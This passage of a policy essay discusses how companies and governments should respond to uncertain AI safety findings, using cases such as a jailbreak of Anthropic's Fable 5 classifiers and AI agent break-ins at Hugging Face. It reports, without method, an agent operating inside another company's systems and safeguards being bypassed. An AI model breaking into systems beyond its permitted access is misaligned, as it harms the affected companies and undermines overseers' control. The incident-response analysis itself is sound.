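Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, which matter more than survey answers. But places with many false warnings may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms can be harmful but don't necessarily make the public ignore warnings. The effect may be stronger among security staff, because they see every alarm and soon learn how many are false, whereas most residents never find out.

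### Weaker incentives to search and disclose

Companies may also look less hard for problems if a small finding can lead to a drastic response. Amazon's researchers acted as a careful company would want when they tested a new model and reported a weakness to its developer. The result was the loss of a product in which Amazon was a major investor, and one Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees joked about having "snitched". Anthropic showed the findings to Moussouris, an outside expert. Kahn cites an unnamed source who said this may have made the government more hostile, because officials regarded Moussouris as a political opponent.

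A company that watched these events could conclude that it is safer not to test a competitor's model, or not to show anyone the results. There is no good measure of how often this happens, and some evidence suggests that companies still disclose. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins on 30 July, a month after the government lifted the order, though it could have expected another harsh reaction. But the pressure to disclose was unusually strong that week because OpenAI had just admitted to a much larger case.

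### Margins on top of margins

Several organisations often handle the same finding, and each may add its own allowance for missing cases. Suppose an evaluator finds 10 cases, has good reason to think the true number is 30, and reports 30. The company treats that figure as an unadjusted count, triples it and prepares for 90. The government does the same with the company's figure and plans for 270. That is nine times as many cases as the evidence supports, although each organisation's adjustment would have been right if it had been the only one.

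The error is easy to avoid if each organisation passes on the raw count, its best estimate and its reasonable worst case as separate figures. Whoever makes the decision can then correct for missing cases only once.

A low threshold already allows for the danger of missing a severe case. If the best estimate of *p* is 2% and the threshold is 5%, the formula doesn't call for escalation, even though it treats missing a severe case as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who triples the 2% "to be safe" gets 6% and escalates anyway. Uncertainty about what investigators have missed should change the estimate of *p*, and the threshold should depend on how much worse a missed severe case is than a false alarm.

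Something similar may have happened in June. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small failure would still leave the dangerous ones blocked. It called this a "safety margin" and had made it larger than for any earlier release. In the company's view, Amazon's jailbreak unblocked only requests within this margin. If that is right, the government reacted to a breach of the margin as though dangerous requests had got through. A company that expects this reaction has a reason to set narrower margins, so that there are fewer breaches to report.

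### Cheap and reversible steps first

A rule can respond early without responding drastically. Each possible step has its own break-even threshold, as in this invented example:

| Step | Cost if the case is mild | Extra loss averted if it is severe | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a second team to look | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |
| Pause one test for a day | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Stop all testing for two weeks | 20 | 40 | 33% |
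| Withdraw a released model | 100 | 60 | 63% |

The third column shows only the damage a step prevents beyond what the less disruptive steps above it would prevent. Once a company has paused the test that caused the trouble, stopping everything else prevents less additional damage than it would have on its own, so the company needs stronger evidence to justify it.

Reviewing alarms before acting on them can also make a poor trigger worth using. Suppose a reviewer checks every alarm in the earlier example, recognises 90% of the severe cases and wrongly passes on 10% of the others, and each review subtracts 0.1 from the net benefit. The reviewer passes on 18 of the narrow trigger's 108 alarms, of which about 8 are right, and the net benefit rises from 81 to 141. The wide trigger improves even more, from −99 to 118. These figures hold only if the reviewer doesn't make the same mistakes as the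 trigger and no serious damage happens during the review. When an agent may already be inside another company's systems, pausing it first and reviewing afterwards is safer, as OpenAI's new rule for its on-call staff requires.

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in in graduated steps. It paused some of its training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. This let some work continue while the work that most worried the company was on hold.

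In June, the US government took one of the most disruptive steps first and milder ones afterwards. It could have asked for a comparison with other models, or for a temporary block on the affected requests, before cutting off every user. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to a weaker model, so a temporary block would have left its other uses available. The government might also have started with a partial release like that of 26 June.

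### Provisional levels and conditions for lowering them

A *provisional level* is a severity level assigned before the facts are settled, with a date for review. It allows an early response without committing anyone to the first estimate. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that the model reached that level, so the cautious first classification was right in this case.

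A review date does little good unless the rule also specifies what happens if nobody has new evidence by then. A measure that imposes little burden, such as closer monitoring, can reasonably continue until someone shows that it is unnecessary. A burdensome one, such as a temporary ban, should end unless the people responsible renew it and give their reasons. Otherwise it can last simply because nobody wants to be blamed for lifting it.

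Written conditions for lowering a level also prevent a company from relaxing too soon, as OpenAI did when it restarted its evaluations on 7 July. But the conditions have to be achievable. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, US officials wanted safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say that no AI model has such safeguards and that nobody knows how to build them. If the government had insisted on them, the order could have lasted indefinitely. It eventually accepted a classifier that blocks one technique almost every time, along with promises of closer cooperation. A written condition of that kind on 12 June would have given Anthropic a definite goal.

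A shared severity scale can help people agree on such conditions. Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The June outline scored a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability but high on ease of discovery once news of it had spread, so people would still have to decide which score matters more.

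In the June outline, Anthropic promised to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks "upon confirmation of severity". Like laws that wait for confirmed harm, this delays action when only early evidence is available. Countermeasures that impose little burden could start on reasonable suspicion, with confirmation required only for the more burdensome ones.

### Protecting people who report early

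People will report weak evidence only if doing so is unlikely to hurt them. Gomez and colleagues mention a useful precedent from civil aviation, where international rules require investigators to examine near misses under a no-blame principle. A similar rule for AI could protect employees, outside testers and companies that report a problem promptly, while still allowing penalties for hiding evidence or ignoring a known danger. If the protection also covered reckless behaviour, a company could avoid responsibility by reporting its own negligence.

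Anthropic has opened a channel where researchers can submit possible Fable 5 jailbreaks, and it promised to have a team watch the main reporting channels at all hours. This makes reporting easier, but a company can't protect its users or its testers from a government's reaction. To protect them, the government would have to say in advance that the evidence in a report will be checked first, and that it will use measures such as a forced withdrawal only for findings that pass the check. Better protection would also bring in more reports, many of them mild or mistaken, so reporting channels would need enough staff to check them quickly.
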